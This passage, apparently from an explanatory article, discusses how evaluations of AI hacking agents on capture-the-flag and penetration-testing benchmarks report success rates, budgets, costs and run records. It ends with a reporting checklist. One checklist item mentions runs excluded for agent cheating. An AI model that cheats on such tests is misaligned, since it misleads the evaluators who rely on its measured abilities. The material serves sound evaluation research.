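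Even within one benchmark, the mix of tasks can greatly change an agent's success rate. Of the 200 tasks in NYU CTF Bench, 125 come from qualifying rounds and 75 from finals, which tend to be harder. Suppose an agent solves 40% of the qualifying tasks and 8% of the finals tasks, for an overall success rate of 28%. If another evaluator tested the same agent only on qualifying tasks, it would appear to have improved by 12 percentage points.

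How much extra runs help also depends on the difficulty of the task. In the original Cybench tests, the hardest task that any agent solved without guidance had taken the fastest human team 11 minutes, while the benchmark's slowest task had taken the fastest team more than 24 hours. Extra runs might help on tasks near the limit of an agent's ability, but would probably make little difference on tasks that take people a day.

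When an evaluator can test only a few settings, budgets deserve priority over settings like temperature, which controls how random a model's responses are. Budgets strongly affected success in the experiments described earlier. When *PentestEval* varied temperature across three common values, the average scores for its stages changed by at most 0.03. Its whole-operation tests do not vary the budget in the same way, so they give no comparable figure for the effect of extra attempts.

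### Remedies and their costs

Evaluators could avoid many of these problems by reporting success over a range of budgets. Wei and colleagues recommend raising the limits until success stops increasing, and Irregular recommends reporting the cost per success. If evaluators published a record of each run, readers could calculate both, as well as the success rate for different numbers of runs.

The main objection is expense. Chen and colleagues ran eight combinations of model and scaffold three times on each of 203 tasks, for a total of almost 4,900 runs. Ten runs per task would raise the total to more than 16,000. University groups may have to choose between testing one agent with many runs per task and testing several agents with a few.

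The cost also depends on the length of the runs. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average. At that rate, ten runs on each of 40 tasks would cost about $4,000, and testing eight models in four scaffolds each would cost about $128,000. That may be reasonable for a large AI company assessing a new model, but few academic groups could afford to repeat the tests every few months.

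Some improvements take much less work. An evaluator who has already made three runs per task can publish the number of successes at each task and the number of runs that reached a limit without running anything again. To find out whether a higher limit would help, the evaluator can save the state of the runs that reached the original limit and continue only those, provided the agent did not know that limit.

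Evaluators can also run more attempts on the tasks where extra attempts provide the most information. Ten more attempts will probably change little for a task that an agent has always solved, but they would give a much better estimate of pass@k for a task it has solved once in three tries. Evaluators who do this need to report the rule they used to add attempts, because stopping as soon as an agent succeeds would make its success rate look too high.

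Confidentiality is a stronger objection to publishing full records, which can include working attacks, passwords and weaknesses that a software developer has not yet fixed. *PentestEval* plans to remove such details before releasing its materials. Full records can also reveal the solutions to private tasks, making those tasks less useful for testing future models that may have learned the solutions.

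Neither concern applies to most of the information needed to compare success rates. Without describing any attack, an evaluator can replace each task's name with a code and publish one line per run, giving the result, the turns and tokens used, the cost and the reason the run stopped. Readers could then calculate pass@k, draw a success curve and compare scaffolds on the same tasks.

Records of step attempts need slightly more care, since the name of a step may reveal how an attack works. Numbers can replace the names. If the numbered records would still reveal too much, an independent evaluator could examine the full records and publish the recalculated rates.

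### What a report needs to state

- **The starting point:** what the agent could access, what it knew about the target, and which steps someone else had already completed.
- **The attempt:** whether the success rate counts step attempts, runs or tasks, and exactly when a try begins and ends.
- **The limits:** the cap on each run and its unit, whether the agent knew about it, and how many runs reached it.
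- **The rule after a failure:** what happened to the environment and the agent's memory, and who chose the state to which the agent returned.
- **The help:** any hints, corrections or feedback, and whether receiving them used up a try.
- **The results for each task:** the number of runs and successes, with codes in place of task names if necessary.
- **The exclusions:** which runs the evaluators repeated or left out because of refusals, technical errors or cheating, and how the result changes if they count as failures.
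- **The system and its costs:** the versions of the model and scaffold, and the tokens, time and money used in each run.
- **The defences:** whether anyone could detect the agent, and what happened when they did.
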